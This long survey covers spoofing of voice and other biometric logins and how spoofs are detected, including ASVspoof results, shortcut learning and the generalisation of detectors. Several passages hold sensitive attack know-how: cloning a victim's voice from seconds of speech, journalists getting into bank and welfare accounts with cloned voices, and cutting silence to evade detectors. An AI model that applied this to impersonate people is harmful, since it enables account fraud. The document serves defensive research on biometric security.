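Fingerprints are among the most accurate biometric traits. In the large tests that Jain and colleagues list, fingerprint searches missed the right person 0.1% of the time and iris searches 0.6%, while face searches missed far more often. However, the fingerprint searches used all ten fingers, and the databases differed in size. Yet the project found fingerprints easier to spoof than gait, a less accurate trait, though no trait was safe without protection.

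The properties that make a trait accurate probably explain much of this. A fingerprint changes little, so a copy stays useful for years. A single picture can capture its fixed pattern, and a thief can then spend months on the copy, as Rascagneres and Ventura did, before going near the victim's phone. Anyone can film a person's walk from across the street, but the thief then has to imitate it himself, with legs of a different length, for as long as he is on camera.

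## How voices are faked, and how the fakes are detected

Speaking, like walking, is a behaviour, and an attacker who imitates a customer's voice with his own usually does it badly. But a loudspeaker can reproduce her voice, whereas no common device can reproduce her walk. The attacker can record her in conversation or over the telephone, as Sahidullah and colleagues note, or take her speech from a video she has posted. He needs no moulds or masks, because software can make the copy and, on a telephone call, also deliver it.

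A customer's voice changes with colds, tiredness and mood, so the comparator has to accept a fairly wide range of sounds, which leaves room for an imperfect copy. The telephone line also removes signs of faking. A traditional call carries sound sampled 8,000 times a second, which cannot represent frequencies above 4,000 Hz, so any flaw above that limit is lost before the sound reaches the bank. Compression also makes speakers harder to tell apart. With the reference comparator for the ASVspoof 5 challenge, Wang and colleagues measured an EER of 2.2% on uncompressed speech and 6.0% on compressed speech, with no spoofs in either test.

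### Mimicry

Human mimics mainly change their pitch, and sometimes shift their formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that give each vowel its sound. They also copy the victim's rhythm and favourite words. This may convince a listener, but much of what distinguishes one speaker from another comes from anatomy. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) lists the length of the vocal folds and the shape of the vocal tract, which a mimic can alter only within limits.

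The experiments that Sahidullah and colleagues review mostly fit this explanation. In one, professional impersonators seemed to be better impostors than amateurs, but they did not fool the system. In another, which recruited amateurs and professionals online, the mimics raised their average scores but did not exceed the victims' own scores. An attacker can still succeed with a lower score than the victim's, however, as long as it reaches the system's threshold. Two professionals imitating well-known politicians did increase the errors of an identification system. A study of three more modern verification systems also found higher error rates on average, by an amount that depended on the mimic and the system.

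Other work suggests that a mimic is more likely to succeed if the comparator already scores his normal voice as similar to the victim's. This may explain how a non-identical twin got into his brother's HSBC account, though he needed eight tries.

These studies are small because nobody had assembled a large collection of imitated speech, whereas software can produce hundreds of thousands of synthetic samples. Sahidullah and colleagues found no research on detecting mimics. A mimic's speech is live, so the comparator alone has to reject it.

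### Replay

Replay takes no skill and works much better. In an early experiment, researchers spliced together recordings of spoken digits, and the comparator's false acceptance rate rose from 1% to 89% for men and from 5% to 100% for women. In another, replacing ordinary impostors with replays over telephone channels raised the EER from about 1% to almost 70%. An EER above 50% means the comparator tended to score the replays higher than the genuine attempts.

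Those comparators are old, but newer ones have no obvious advantage here because engineers train them to ignore the effects of microphones and rooms. Sahidullah and colleagues also suspect that modern methods of compensating for the channel leave some systems vulnerable.

A spoof detector can look for those effects, such as the weaker low frequencies from a small loudspeaker or the echoes added by a second room. One comparator had an EER of 40% under replay attacks. Adding a check for such effects lowered this to 29%, and a different check lowered it to 10%.

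In *ASVspoof 2019*, Todisco, Wang and colleagues (2019) simulated replays with different recording distances and loudspeakers. Both the comparator and the detectors made more errors when the thief had recorded from close by and used a good loudspeaker.

A bank can also detect replays by storing past calls and rejecting a new one that matches any of them too closely, since nobody says a passphrase in exactly the same way twice. In a study with 175 speakers, a method borrowed from music recognition detected replays with an EER as low as 1.0%. However, this works only if the bank already has the original on file, so it cannot catch the first use of a recording that the thief made elsewhere, such as in a café.

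### Speech synthesis

A speech synthesiser first works out from a text which sounds to produce, and with what stress and timing, then generates the waveform. Engineers have changed their approach to the second step about once a decade. Unit selection, from the 1990s, joins short pieces chosen from a large store of one person's recorded speech. In the 2000s, statistical models began to predict a compact description of the sound instead, which a program called a vocoder turned into a waveform. Neural networks now do much of this work.

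Even the statistical models were good enough to fool comparators. One system that accepted no ordinary impostors accepted over 70% of synthetic speech adapted to its users. That test had only 20 speakers, but a later one with about 300 found acceptance rates of 81% and 86% for two comparators. These results are unsurprising because the synthesiser is designed to reproduce the victim's spectrum, the distribution of energy over frequencies, and the comparators of the time also worked from the spectrum.

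Software can detect synthetic speech from properties that the synthesiser's designers neglected or could not model well. People are fairly insensitive to phase, the relative timing of the waves that make up a sound, so vocoders use a simplified version of it, which software can detect. Statistical synthesis also tends to make the pitch too smooth, while unit selection makes it jump where recorded segments are joined.

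Such traces disappear once attackers stop using the methods that leave them. A neural network that generates the waveform directly doesn't have to simplify the phase, and one trained on enough speech can produce a more natural melody.

### Voice conversion

Voice conversion starts from the thief's own speech instead of a text. A typical modern system extracts the words and pitch from it and combines them with a description of the victim's voice to generate new speech. The new speech can therefore keep the thief's natural rhythm and pauses. If the software is fast enough, the thief can also answer a bank employee's questions in the victim's voice.

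In one early experiment, the comparator's EER rose from 10% to over 60% when converted voices replaced ordinary impostors. Another experiment tested five comparators on converted speech that listeners could easily recognise as fake. All five were vulnerable, and even the most robust one's false acceptance rate rose from 3% to over 17%.

Conversion and synthesis often use the same vocoders, so they can leave the same traces. But conversion software can keep the natural phase of the attacker's speech, and if it does, a detector that checks the phase will probably miss it. Another early detector checked whether speech varied too little from one instant to the next, as converted speech did, and reached an equal error rate below 3%. Sahidullah and colleagues doubted that this kind of check would work on speech from newer networks, which model longer stretches of speech.

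### Copying a voice from a few seconds of speech

Two of the synthesis attacks in the first ASVspoof challenge, in 2015, were adapted to each victim's voice using 20 and 40 recorded utterances, respectively. According to a 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues, voice-cloning programs now need only a few seconds of speech, and using them takes no special expertise.

Voice-cloning programs need only a little of the victim's speech because they have already learned from many other people how speech varies. The program passes the victim's recording through a speaker encoder, a network much like the one in the bank's comparator, which reduces it to an embedding. The synthesiser then reads any text in the voice that the embedding describes, without further training, which researchers call zero-shot cloning. Because the two networks are so similar, progress in speaker verification can help attackers.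 One of the more dangerous attacks in the 2019 challenge used an encoder trained for speaker verification, and it fooled the comparator and was hard to detect.

More speech can still improve the copy. When designing ASVspoof 5, the organisers tried amounts of speech from 10 seconds to 20 minutes and kept three that differed substantially in their effect on a comparator. About 10 seconds represented a secret recording of the victim using the voice login, 30 seconds a clip found online, and 20 minutes the result of a thorough search.

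Cloned voices also convince people. In one study that Sun and colleagues review, listeners judged clones from a commercial program to be the same person as the real speaker about 80% of the time. They correctly judged whether a voice was artificial only about 60% of the time.

Journalists have tried such programs on real voice logins. In February 2023, Joseph Cox of Vice got into his own account at Lloyds Bank in Britain with a synthetic copy of his voice. The next month, Guardian Australia reported that one of its journalists had done the same at Centrelink, the Australian government's welfare agency, with a clone made from four minutes of speech. Cox also needed his date of birth, and the Guardian journalist needed his customer number. Both men were copying their own voices, so they could record as much clean speech as they liked, and two successes are not enough to estimate a success rate.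 But they show that ordinary users of commercial software could defeat logins that a bank and a government relied on.

### How the detectors work

The oldest kind of detector for speech uses hand-designed features. It cuts the sound into frames lasting a few hundredths of a second, measures the energy at different frequencies in each frame, and summarises the result in a short list of numbers called cepstral coefficients. Mel-frequency coefficients use a frequency scale that imitates the ear and gives most detail to low frequencies, whereas linear-frequency coefficients keep more detail at high frequencies, where people are less likely to notice a synthesiser's mistakes. The detector fits one statistical model to the features of natural speech and another to those of spoofs, and uses both models to calculate the log-likelihood difference Λ.

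Hand-made features can only capture differences that an engineer thought to measure. RawNet2, a neural network that the ASVspoof 5 organisers used as a baseline, takes the raw waveform as input, in four-second pieces (64,000 samples). A bank of 20 fixed filters splits the sound into frequency bands. Several layers then learn which patterns in those bands distinguish spoofs from real speech, and a recurrent layer processes the sound in order and combines the evidence into one score.

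The other baseline, AASIST, starts with a similar encoder but treats frequency bands and moments in time as nodes in a network. It learns how strongly each node should influence the others. This could help it detect flaws that are noticeable only when frequency and timing are considered together, such as an odd sound in one frequency band at the start of certain words.

Both networks learn from labelled examples of genuine and fake speech, and a varied set of these is expensive to collect. The most successful recent detectors therefore start from a large model, such as wav2vec 2.0 or WavLM, that has already been trained on unlabelled speech. In that training, developers hide parts of each recording and the model learns to infer the missing parts. This requires no fake speech, and the model can learn a great deal about how real speech normally sounds. The detector's developers then add a small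 classifier and train it together with the model on labelled genuine and fake speech.

Developers also add noise, echoes and telephone compression to the training data so that the detector doesn't treat them as signs of forgery. One useful method is to pass genuine recordings through a vocoder. Each copy has the same speaker and words as the original, so the vocoder's traces are almost the only difference the detector can learn from.

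### The ASVspoof challenges from 2015 to 2021

Before 2015, researchers mostly tested detectors on their own small collections of fakes, so nobody could compare the results. The ASVspoof challenges gave every team the same training data and then an unlabeled test set.

The first challenge used clean recordings of 106 speakers and ten methods of synthesis and conversion. The fakes raised the average EER of a good comparator from about 2% to 36% for men and 40% for women. Sixteen teams entered detectors. The best one used hand-made features and had an average EER of 1.2%, with 0.4% on the five methods included in the training data and 2.0% on the five missing from it.

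The 2017 challenge focused on replay attacks. Volunteers in several countries played back smartphone recordings and re-recorded them, using roughly 60 combinations of room, loudspeaker and recorder. They played digital copies of the original speech, so the replays lacked the traces that a hidden microphone would usually leave in a thief's recording.

In 2019, the organisers tested both kinds of attack, this time with simulated replays. The best detector of synthetic and converted speech had an EER of 0.22%, compared with 8.1% for the better baseline. The best replay detector had an EER of 0.39%, compared with 11.0% for the better baseline on that task. The best detector of synthetic and converted speech combined several classifiers, and its team's best single classifier did much worse.

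Todisco and colleagues also found that the attacks most dangerous to the comparator were not always the hardest to detect. One conversion method raised the comparator's EER only from 2.5% to 3.9%, but detectors missed it more often than any other attack. Another attack raised the EER to almost 65% but was easy to detect.

*ASVspoof 2021* (2022) points out that earlier recordings had been nearly free of noise and compression. The 2019 results may therefore have made the problem look closer to solved than it was. The 2021 challenge added the effects of transmission and compression, along with a wider range of fakes.

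### ASVspoof 5

For the fifth challenge, held in 2024, the organisers replaced the studio recordings with audiobooks that almost 2,000 volunteers had recorded at home with their own microphones. Specialists in speech synthesis faked these voices with 32 methods. Eight methods appeared only in the training data, eight only in the data for tuning detectors, and 16 only in the test. No speaker appeared in more than one of the three sets. Some specialists also tried their fakes on stand-in comparators and detectors, then adjusted their methods to make the fakes more effective. Seven of the 16 test attacks included adversarial filters, alterations designed to mislead a classifier.

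The reference comparator, a version of ECAPA-TDNN, had an EER of about 5% against ordinary impostors. Against the fakes, its EER was 32% overall and ranged from 10% to 50%. The table compares it with AASIST, the better of the two baseline detectors, on some of the attacks without adversarial filters.

| Attack | Method | Comparator's EER | AASIST's EER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaryTTS | Unit selection | 49.8% | 60.0% |
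| ZMM-TTS | Neural cloning | 44.6% | 16.4% |
| YourTTS | Neural cloning | 38.4% | 32.1% |
| XTTS | Neural cloning | 31.9% | 8.9% |
| DiffVC | Voice conversion | 10.0% | 21.0% |
| All 16 test attacks | | 32.1% | 29.1% |

The most effective attack used the oldest technology, MaryTTS. It joins pieces of the victim's real speech, so within each piece the comparator is measuring her actual voice. The comparator's EER for telling these fakes from genuine attempts was almost 50%, hardly better than guessing, and AASIST did even worse. A program that predicts how natural speech sounds to listeners could tell MaryTTS from real speech fairly well, with an EER of 13%, but it could not do so for YourTTS, which it rated about as natural as the real recordings. A member of the bank's staff might therefore notice a MaryTTS fake that the comparator and AASIST miss.

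AASIST and RawNet2 had done well on earlier challenges, but here their EERs were 29% and 36%. The best entry trained only on the supplied data had an EER of 8.6%. The best entry allowed to use outside data and pre-trained models had an EER of 2.6%. With only the supplied data, the same team's detectors, built on RawNet2 and AASIST, had an EER of 14.3%. The rules barred any model whose training data overlapped with the test speakers, so the large pre-trained model did not have the advantage of having been trained on their voices.

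In their 2026 analysis, Wang and colleagues found that MaryTTS was the hardest attack for detectors trained on the supplied data. For detectors with pre-trained models, YourTTS was the hardest and MaryTTS was among the easiest. The ranking of the best detectors also changed from one attack to another, and none was best on all of them. The organisers saw this as a sign that detectors had learned the peculiarities of particular kinds of fake. They also found high error rates when they tested four of the top five detectors on older data.

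Compression with a neural network caused detectors more trouble than any other transmission condition. A neural codec encodes speech and regenerates it with a network much like a synthesiser's vocoder, so genuine speech that passes through it acquires some of the traces of a fake. Software that removes background noise may have the same effect. A detector that relies on vocoder traces will reject honest callers whose telephone or meeting software regenerates their speech. Wang and colleagues think the definition of a spoof needs to change as such processing spreads.

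### A separate detector or a joint system

A bank that wants both a comparator and a spoof detector can build two classifiers and combine their scores, or train one system to make the whole decision. In theory, the joint system has an advantage because it receives the customer's enrolled speech along with the new sample, while an ordinary detector receives only the new sample. The joint system could therefore learn to detect when a caller sounds like the customer but lacks some detail of her real voice.

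However, training a single model for both tasks creates a conflict, because the detector relies on traces that the comparator should ignore. Varied fakes for training are also scarce, while recordings of different speakers are plentiful. With separate classifiers, the bank can replace the detector when a new kind of fake appears and keep the comparator.

ASVspoof 5 tested both designs. The organisers' joint baseline beat their separate one, with an a-DCF (the cost measure for whole systems, where lower is better) of 0.57 against 0.68. But the separate baseline used AASIST, which was so weak on these fakes that the comparator did almost as well without it, at 0.69. Wang and colleagues caution against concluding from this that separate systems are worse, and all the top entries combined separate classifiers. The best had an a-DCF of 0.28 with the supplied data and below 0.08 with outside data.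 It used one comparator and twelve detectors, so the team evidently expected to gain more from better spoof detection than from better voice matching.

Joint systems have improved since. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) describes a system whose comparator and detector share one encoder. Its detector had an EER of 3.6% on a version of ASVspoof 5 without neural codecs, ranging from 0.5% for XTTS to 7.7% for YourTTS. The joint system of Tan and colleagues had more difficulty with MaryTTS and adversarial filters, and some of these fakes scored in the same range as live speakers. Tan and colleagues suggest that such fakes may have fewer of the usual flaws, or flaws that resemble differences between speakers. For now, the evidence favours separate classifiers, but mainly because the strongest teams chose them, and nobody in the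 challenge compared the two designs with equally good detectors.

### Error rates below 1%

Commercial detectors have since achieved error rates well below the best challenge results. In *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) ran their company's detector on all 680,774 recordings in the ASVspoof 5 detection test and measured an EER of 0.14%. At its normal setting, the detector missed 302 of 542,086 fakes and wrongly flagged 219 of 138,688 genuine recordings. The paper also quotes EERs of 0.38% to 0.79% for four other companies' products, taken from the public leaderboard Speech DF Arena. The leaderboard does not state exactly which recordings it used.

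Telephone compression made little difference to the Neural Defend detector. Its EER was 0.13% on speech compressed as in older mobile calls, so compression seems to leave enough evidence for a good detector to use. YourTTS again produced the most missed fakes, 146 of the 302, but these were only 0.4% of the YourTTS recordings.

The drop from 2.6% to 0.14% probably overstates how much detectors have improved, because the test has become easier to prepare for. Entrants in 2024 had to detect 16 attacks that were missing from the official training data. The organisers have since published the database, and anyone can download YourTTS or XTTS and generate training examples. Selvarajan and colleagues did not tune their model to the benchmark, but a developer who collects fakes from popular programs will include some of the programs used in the benchmark.

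ASVspoof 5 also contains no replays. Its test of whole systems covers only thieves who feed the fake directly into the telephone line, not those who play it through a loudspeaker. Selvarajan and colleagues tested the loudspeaker case with EchoFake, a collection of real and fake speech that its creators played through loudspeakers and recorded again. Earlier detectors that had not been trained on EchoFake had EERs of 38% to 56%. The new detector's EER was less than half the lowest of these, but it was less accurate on EchoFake than on ASVspoof 5.

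## Why spoof detectors fail on fakes unlike those they were trained on

Selvarajan and colleagues measured an EER of 0.14% on ASVspoof 5, but many detectors do much worse when tested on a different collection of recordings. The usual explanation is that a detector learns to use any difference between the genuine and fake examples in its training data, whatever the cause. Some differences come from the faking itself, but others come from the way researchers recorded, trimmed or stored the data. Fakes made another way may lack those accidental differences, and a detector that relies on them will then miss the fakes. Test recordings usually come from the same source as the training recordings and share their quirks, so the test score overstates how well the detector would protect a bank.

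### The silence before the speech

Researchers call reliance on such accidental differences shortcut learning. The best-known example in speech is the silence at the start of a recording. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only the length of this silence in each ASVspoof 2019 recording. Its EER on synthetic and converted speech was 15.1%, where guessing would give 50%. It also classified up to 85% of the recordings correctly, but a detector that called everything fake would do better on a test set with a similar mix to the training set, where about nine in ten recordings are fake.

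The silence differs because someone reading into a microphone usually pauses before starting, while developers of speech synthesisers trim such pauses from their training data. The synthetic speech therefore starts almost at once.

Full detectors apparently used this difference too. When Müller and colleagues trained RawNet2 on trimmed recordings, its EER rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. Three other networks had EERs of 6% to 8% with the silence intact. Without reliable access to it, none got below 19%, worse than the network given only the length of the silence. Adding that length as an input did not help the networks, presumably because they were already extracting it from the sound.

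However, trimming pauses also removes room noise and breathing, which a synthesiser may reproduce badly and which Müller and colleagues consider legitimate evidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, found that pauses made with one common vocoder lacked faint background noise or small sounds such as the lips touching. They also found that genuine recordings were silent about 40% of the time and most synthetic speech much less. Converted speech was close to the genuine figure because it starts from a real recording, so the amount of silence is little help in detecting voice conversion.

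Chettri, Stoller and colleagues (2019), in *Ensemble Models for Spoofing Detection in Automatic Speaker Verification*, noticed that the replay recordings from the same challenge tended to end with a longer silence than the genuine ones. In the other half of the challenge, a long silence suggested a genuine recording, so it can hardly be a general sign of faking.

In their experiments, one network had an EER of 6.0% on the original recordings. When they removed the final silence from both the training and the test recordings, the EER was 12.9%, a fairer estimate of what the network could learn from the rest of the sound. When they removed the silence only from the test recordings, the EER was 19.8%. The network trained with the silence had learned to depend on it instead of on better evidence, and a thief could exploit this by cutting the silence off the end of his recording.

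### Testing one cue at a time

Even a detector that has learned the right cues can fail on new data, because a noisy line may hide the traces of a fake. Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, tried to distinguish such failures from shortcut learning by changing one property of the recordings at a time. If performance collapses even though the change leaves the traces of synthesis intact, the detector was probably relying on that property.

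One experiment compared two versions of a detector trained on ASVspoof 2019, both starting from the same large pre-trained speech model. The first version's training recordings were altered only by adding artificial noise, while the second's were altered with a wider mix of changes, including trimming silences. When four seconds of silence were added to the start of the test fakes and the threshold was kept fixed, the first version's detection cost rose more than sixtyfold, while the second's rose by about half.

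The ratio exaggerates the contrast because the first detector started from a cost of almost zero. The approximate costs can be worked out from the published ratios:

| Test recordings | Noise only in training | Wider mix, with trimming |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Silence added to fakes | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Silence added to all recordings | 0.26 | 0.18 |

The first detector clearly relied on the silence. But trimming had made the second much less accurate to begin with, so it still did slightly worse than the first when only the fakes gained silence. It did better than the first only when the genuine recordings gained silence too.

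Rubio and colleagues also added ASVspoof 5 training data, and concluded that more data does not remove a shortcut if the new data has the same bias. The ASVspoof 5 organisers had trimmed the silences in their test recordings but not in their training recordings. The extra data lowered the first detector's cost with silence added to the fakes from 0.26 to about 0.10, which was still many times its cost on unchanged recordings.

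By contrast, compression with one older mobile telephone codec raised the costs of the two original detectors by similar proportions, 81% and 68%. Rubio and colleagues expect this pattern when recording conditions change, because such a change harms all detectors, whereas losing a shortcut harms only the detectors that used it.

### Similar scores from different evidence

Newer detectors still use silence. Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues trained three detectors on ASVspoof 5 for *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?* (2026). All three were built on the pre-trained model WavLM and had EERs between 4.0% and 5.3%. The researchers calculated which moments of a recording contributed most to each score, then listened to those moments in 100 recordings. The detector with an AASIST classifier responded mainly to pauses and background sound, and often treated an unusually clean silence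 as a sign of a fake. Another responded to individual speech sounds such as "s", and the third to word endings and missing frequencies.

To check this, they replaced most of the information about pauses in every test recording with the average for genuine pauses. The AASIST-based detector's EER rose only from 4.1% to 5.1%, but at its original threshold it accepted 99.99% of the fakes. The EER rose so little because the scores of genuine and fake recordings increased together and stayed mostly in the same order. An attacker changes only their own recording, so the EER understates the risk here. The detector built around speech sounds was almost unaffected and accepted 5.5% of the fakes.

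The experiment altered numbers inside the network rather than the sound, so nobody could carry it out as an attack by telephone. It also supports some of the labels better than others. Smoothing over the loudest speech sounds made no difference to the detector that supposedly relied on speech sounds, but it raised the AASIST-based detector's EER to 17.8%. Staněk and colleagues think the AASIST-based detector was reacting to the artificial edit.

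An unnaturally clean pause is a real trace of synthesis, unlike a silence trimmed during dataset preparation. It is still weak evidence for security purposes, because an attacker can probably cover it with recorded room noise without making the voice less convincing. A detector needs traces that are hard to remove, but a benchmark doesn't measure that difficulty. Two detectors with the same benchmark score may also miss different fakes in practice.

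### Familiar fakes in new surroundings

Face datasets give an idea of how much a change of camera and surroundings matters. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Lorenz, George and Marcel, 2026) trained detectors on one of four public datasets at a time and tested them on all four. After training on the Replay-Attack dataset, DeepPixBiS, a small network designed to detect face spoofs, made no errors on that dataset's test images. On the other three datasets, the average of its error rates on real and fake faces was 47%, 51% and 61%, where guessing would give 50%.

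All four datasets contain printed photographs and replayed videos, so the detector's training had already covered the main kinds of fake. The cameras, screens, lighting and backgrounds were different. One dataset also includes bent and cut photographs, but an unfamiliar kind of attack can explain only part of such a failure.

Lorenz and colleagues also tested 24 large pre-trained image models. They left each model unchanged and trained only a final layer to separate genuine faces from fakes.

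| Model | Parameters | Error on the same dataset | Error on the other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPixBiS | 3 million | 3.4% | 43.1% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 90 million | 12.6% | 31.6% |
| InternViT-6B | 5.5 billion | 1.6% | 32.0% |

Pre-training helped, but a model about sixty times the size of CLIP ViT-B/32 did no better on unfamiliar datasets, though it did far better on familiar ones. These results are probably close to a worst case, because each detector was trained on only one dataset and the large models could not adapt to the task. Lorenz and colleagues cite other work in which further training with artificial spoofs substantially reduced errors.

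### New kinds of fake

With irises, the kind of fake seems to matter more. For *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected about 81,000 infrared images of eyes, including patterned contact lenses, paper prints and computer-generated irises. They tested five pre-trained image models, holding back either one dataset or one kind of fake each time. The table shows EERs for DINOv3, unchanged and after light fine-tuning, which adjusts a small number of added parameters.

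| New in the test | Test images | Unchanged | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Clarkson 2017 | 14.3% | 2.3% |
| Kind of fake | Paper prints | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Kind of fake | Contact lenses | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Kind of fake | Generated irises | 34.8% | 49.7% |
| Both | Clarkson 2017, paper prints | 33.3% | 13.9% |
| Both | Notre Dame 2015, contact lenses | 50.0% | 49.7% |

Light fine-tuning cut the error on the new Clarkson dataset to a sixth, but it made DINOv3 useless against generated irises when the training data contained none. Anand and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning fitted the models more closely to the fakes in the training data. They also point out that general image models learn to ignore small changes in texture, which helps them recognise objects but discards evidence of a fake.

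Oddly, paper prints were easier to detect when both the dataset and the kind of fake were new than when only the kind of fake was. The design of the first test, in which only the kind of fake was new, may explain this. When Anand and colleagues held back a kind of fake from training, they also held back the genuine images that went with it. For prints, this could have left the training data with contact-lens images from the Clarkson cameras but no genuine images from them. A detector could then have learned to treat the camera as a sign of a fake. If so, the 50% overstates how badly detectors handle new fakes.

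The contact lens result is more convincing because it was the same in both tests. A patterned lens sits on a living eye, much as a false fingerprint film sits on a living finger. A detector trained to distinguish paper and generated images from an eye may have learned nothing useful about lenses.

Every model had an EER of about 50% on one new dataset of generated irises, although the training data included generated irises from another source. Different software made the two sets, so the new one may in practice have been a new kind of fake.

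Anand and colleagues also fine-tuned all the parameters of two models, which gave EERs of about 50% even on the Clarkson dataset. The training may have failed, however, which would weaken this evidence. In two of the tests, one model had an EER of exactly 50%, with no variation when they resampled the results. A network that gave every image the same score would produce this result.

### Speech from outside the laboratory

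The WildSpoof challenge, for which teams submitted results in late 2025 and early 2026, was meant to move voice research beyond clean, controlled recordings. It had two tracks, one for generating fake speech and the other for speaker verification that resists it (Wu, Jung and colleagues, 2025, *WildSpoof Challenge Evaluation Plan*).

*Spoofing-Aware Speaker Verification via Wavelet Prompt Tuning and Multi-Model Ensembles* (Farhadipour, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a spoof detector trained on the SpoofCeleb dataset, with an equal error rate (EER) of 0.16% on that dataset's test recordings. In the challenge, the team's whole system had an error score (a-DCF, where lower is better) of 0.05 on SpoofCeleb, the lowest of the three teams listed. On another dataset, ASVspoof 5, it scored 0.41, while the other two teams scored 0.04 and 0.03.

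The comparator may account for some of the increase. The other teams' scores show that ASVspoof 5 was not too hard in itself, but they are difficult to interpret without knowing what those teams trained on. If the teams used ASVspoof 5's training data, the recordings would have been more familiar to their systems. *Joint Optimization of ASV and CM tasks* (2026), from another entrant, also reports notably worse results on the final test set. The team suspected harder or unfamiliar conditions but could not check without the labels.

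Detectors did even worse on recordings from social media. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) collected 28 hours of genuine and fake speech by 180 public figures, in 14 languages and from seven platforms, for *ML-ITW*. One detector trained on ASVspoof 2019 had an EER of 0.15% on that challenge's own test, 7.3% on an earlier collection of English speech from YouTube, and 49.4% on the new collection. All 11 detectors they tested had EERs between 40% and 50% on the new collection.

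The language, platform, speakers and faking software all changed at once, so the overall result does not show which of them was the cause. Language alone is unlikely to be the cause, because English was about as hard as the average for the three detectors with published results by language.

The results for individual languages suggest that the detectors were responding to something other than faking. One detector had an EER of 1% for Hebrew but 80% for French, where it usually scored the fakes as more genuine than the real recordings. Some languages have small samples, and the share of fakes differs widely between platforms. YouTube had 11 genuine clips for every fake, while Douyin had about six fakes for every genuine clip. A detector that reacts to a platform's compression could therefore do very well or very badly by accident.

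### Whether broad training gives general cues

ASVspoof 5 provides the best evidence that detectors can generalize to new kinds of fakes. The challenge's test uses none of the faking methods in its training data, and *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) counts 163,560 training fakes from only eight methods. Detectors that Staněk and colleagues trained on the challenge's data still missed only about 4% to 5% of the test fakes at the EER threshold, so they must have learned cues that many of those fakes share with the training fakes.

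Pre-training on a wide range of real speech seems important for detecting unfamiliar fakes. Without it, AASIST and RawNet2 had equal error rates (EERs) of 29% and 36% on the ASVspoof 5 test. *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge* (2025) describes a model pre-trained only on the challenge's own training data. The detectors did very well on the development set, but the best combination had an EER of 20.5% on the test. The systems differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't isolate the value of broader speech data.

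The test is also easier than a bank's task in one respect. The genuine speech in the training and test sets comes from the same collection of audiobooks, so the recording conditions are fairly familiar even though the methods of faking are new. *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* made the conditions more familiar still by applying all seven types of compression from the test data to its training recordings. Its system had an a-DCF of 0.092, which would have placed second among challenge entries that could use outside data. Training this way is sensible if a bank knows which codecs its callers use, but the test then doesn't measure how the system handles an unfamiliar one.

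*Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026), the newest commercial result, reports a minimum detection cost of 0.0036 on ASVspoof 5, about a twentieth of the best challenge entry's. It presents the comparison only as context because the challenge restricted training data. The result does not show whether broad training taught the detector what fakes have in common or merely included fakes much like those in the test. Either would be useful to a bank today, but only general cues would help against fakes made with future software.

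Training on more faking methods might teach a detector general cues, or it might mostly teach it to recognise those particular methods and their close relatives. To test this, researchers could group the methods into families, such as those that share a vocoder, and exclude one family from training. They would train the same detector on five, ten, twenty and forty methods from the other families, using the same total number of recordings each time. If the error on the excluded family fell steadily as methods were added, the detector would be learning general cues. If it fell only when a close relative was added, the detector would mostly be learning particular methods. Genuine and fake recordings would have to be trimmed and compressed in the same way, or the detector might learn to tell them apart by those differences.

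Li and colleagues trained one type of detector on eight different datasets. The best, trained on SpoofCeleb, had an EER of 27.7% on their social media recordings, compared with 42.9% after training on ASVspoof 5 and 49.4% after ASVspoof 2019. The choice of training data clearly matters, but these datasets differ in their speakers and recording conditions as well as in their fakes, so the results don't isolate the effect of the fakes.

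A simpler test would be to fix a detector and its threshold, wait a year, then try it on fakes made with programs released in the meantime. The detector's developers could not have trained it on those fakes, even by accident. Testing it on these fakes and on new genuine calls would give a bank a better estimate of its risk than another score on a public benchmark.

### Detectors trained only on genuine samples

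A more radical response is to train a detector only on genuine samples. This one-class detector learns what they look like and rejects anything too unusual. Because it never trains on known attacks, unseen attacks are in principle no harder for it to detect than known ones.

A one-class detector keeps only the first term of the log-likelihood difference Λ, log *p*(*X* | natural speech). It therefore measures how unusual a sample is rather than whether it is fake, and genuine samples can be unusual too. Anand and colleagues tested nearly 1,800 images of diseased eyes alongside the fakes, although none of these images was an attempt to deceive. A one-class detector trained on healthy eyes would tend to reject these people. Staněk and colleagues likewise found that all three of their detectors tended to flag heavily compressed genuine speech, even though the detectors had been trained on both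 genuine and fake speech.

A fake can also look too normal. Suppose a detector measures 60 independent features, each of which varies in genuine speech according to a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

log *p*(*X*) = constant − ½(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … + *x*₆₀²)

For genuine speech, the sum in brackets averages 60, so the log-likelihood is typically the constant minus 30. A synthesiser that makes speech too smooth might halve the standard deviation of every feature. The sum would then average 15, and the log-likelihood would typically be the constant minus 7.5. The detector would score these fakes as more normal than almost any real recording. Its designer could also make it reject samples that are too close to the average, but this requires some knowledge of how fakes go wrong, which one-class detection was supposed to make unnecessary.

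A detector trained only on genuine speech can still learn shortcuts. If every training recording begins with a pause, the detector may treat the pause as part of normal speech. It would then reject a customer whose telephone trims silence, and a thief could add a pause to make a fake seem normal. One-class detection seems most useful as an additional warning where the bank controls the recording conditions, because what counts as "unusual" is then fairly specific. It is less suited to calls that could come from any telephone in any place.

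### Varied data, larger models and updates

Varied training data is a safer remedy, provided that the variety breaks the accidental link between a cue and the label. Passing genuine and fake speech through the same rooms, codecs and trimming software would break it, but recording more speakers in the same studio would not. Experiments by Rubio and colleagues suggest that developers should expect a worse benchmark score afterwards, because the detector can no longer use the shortcut that raised its score.

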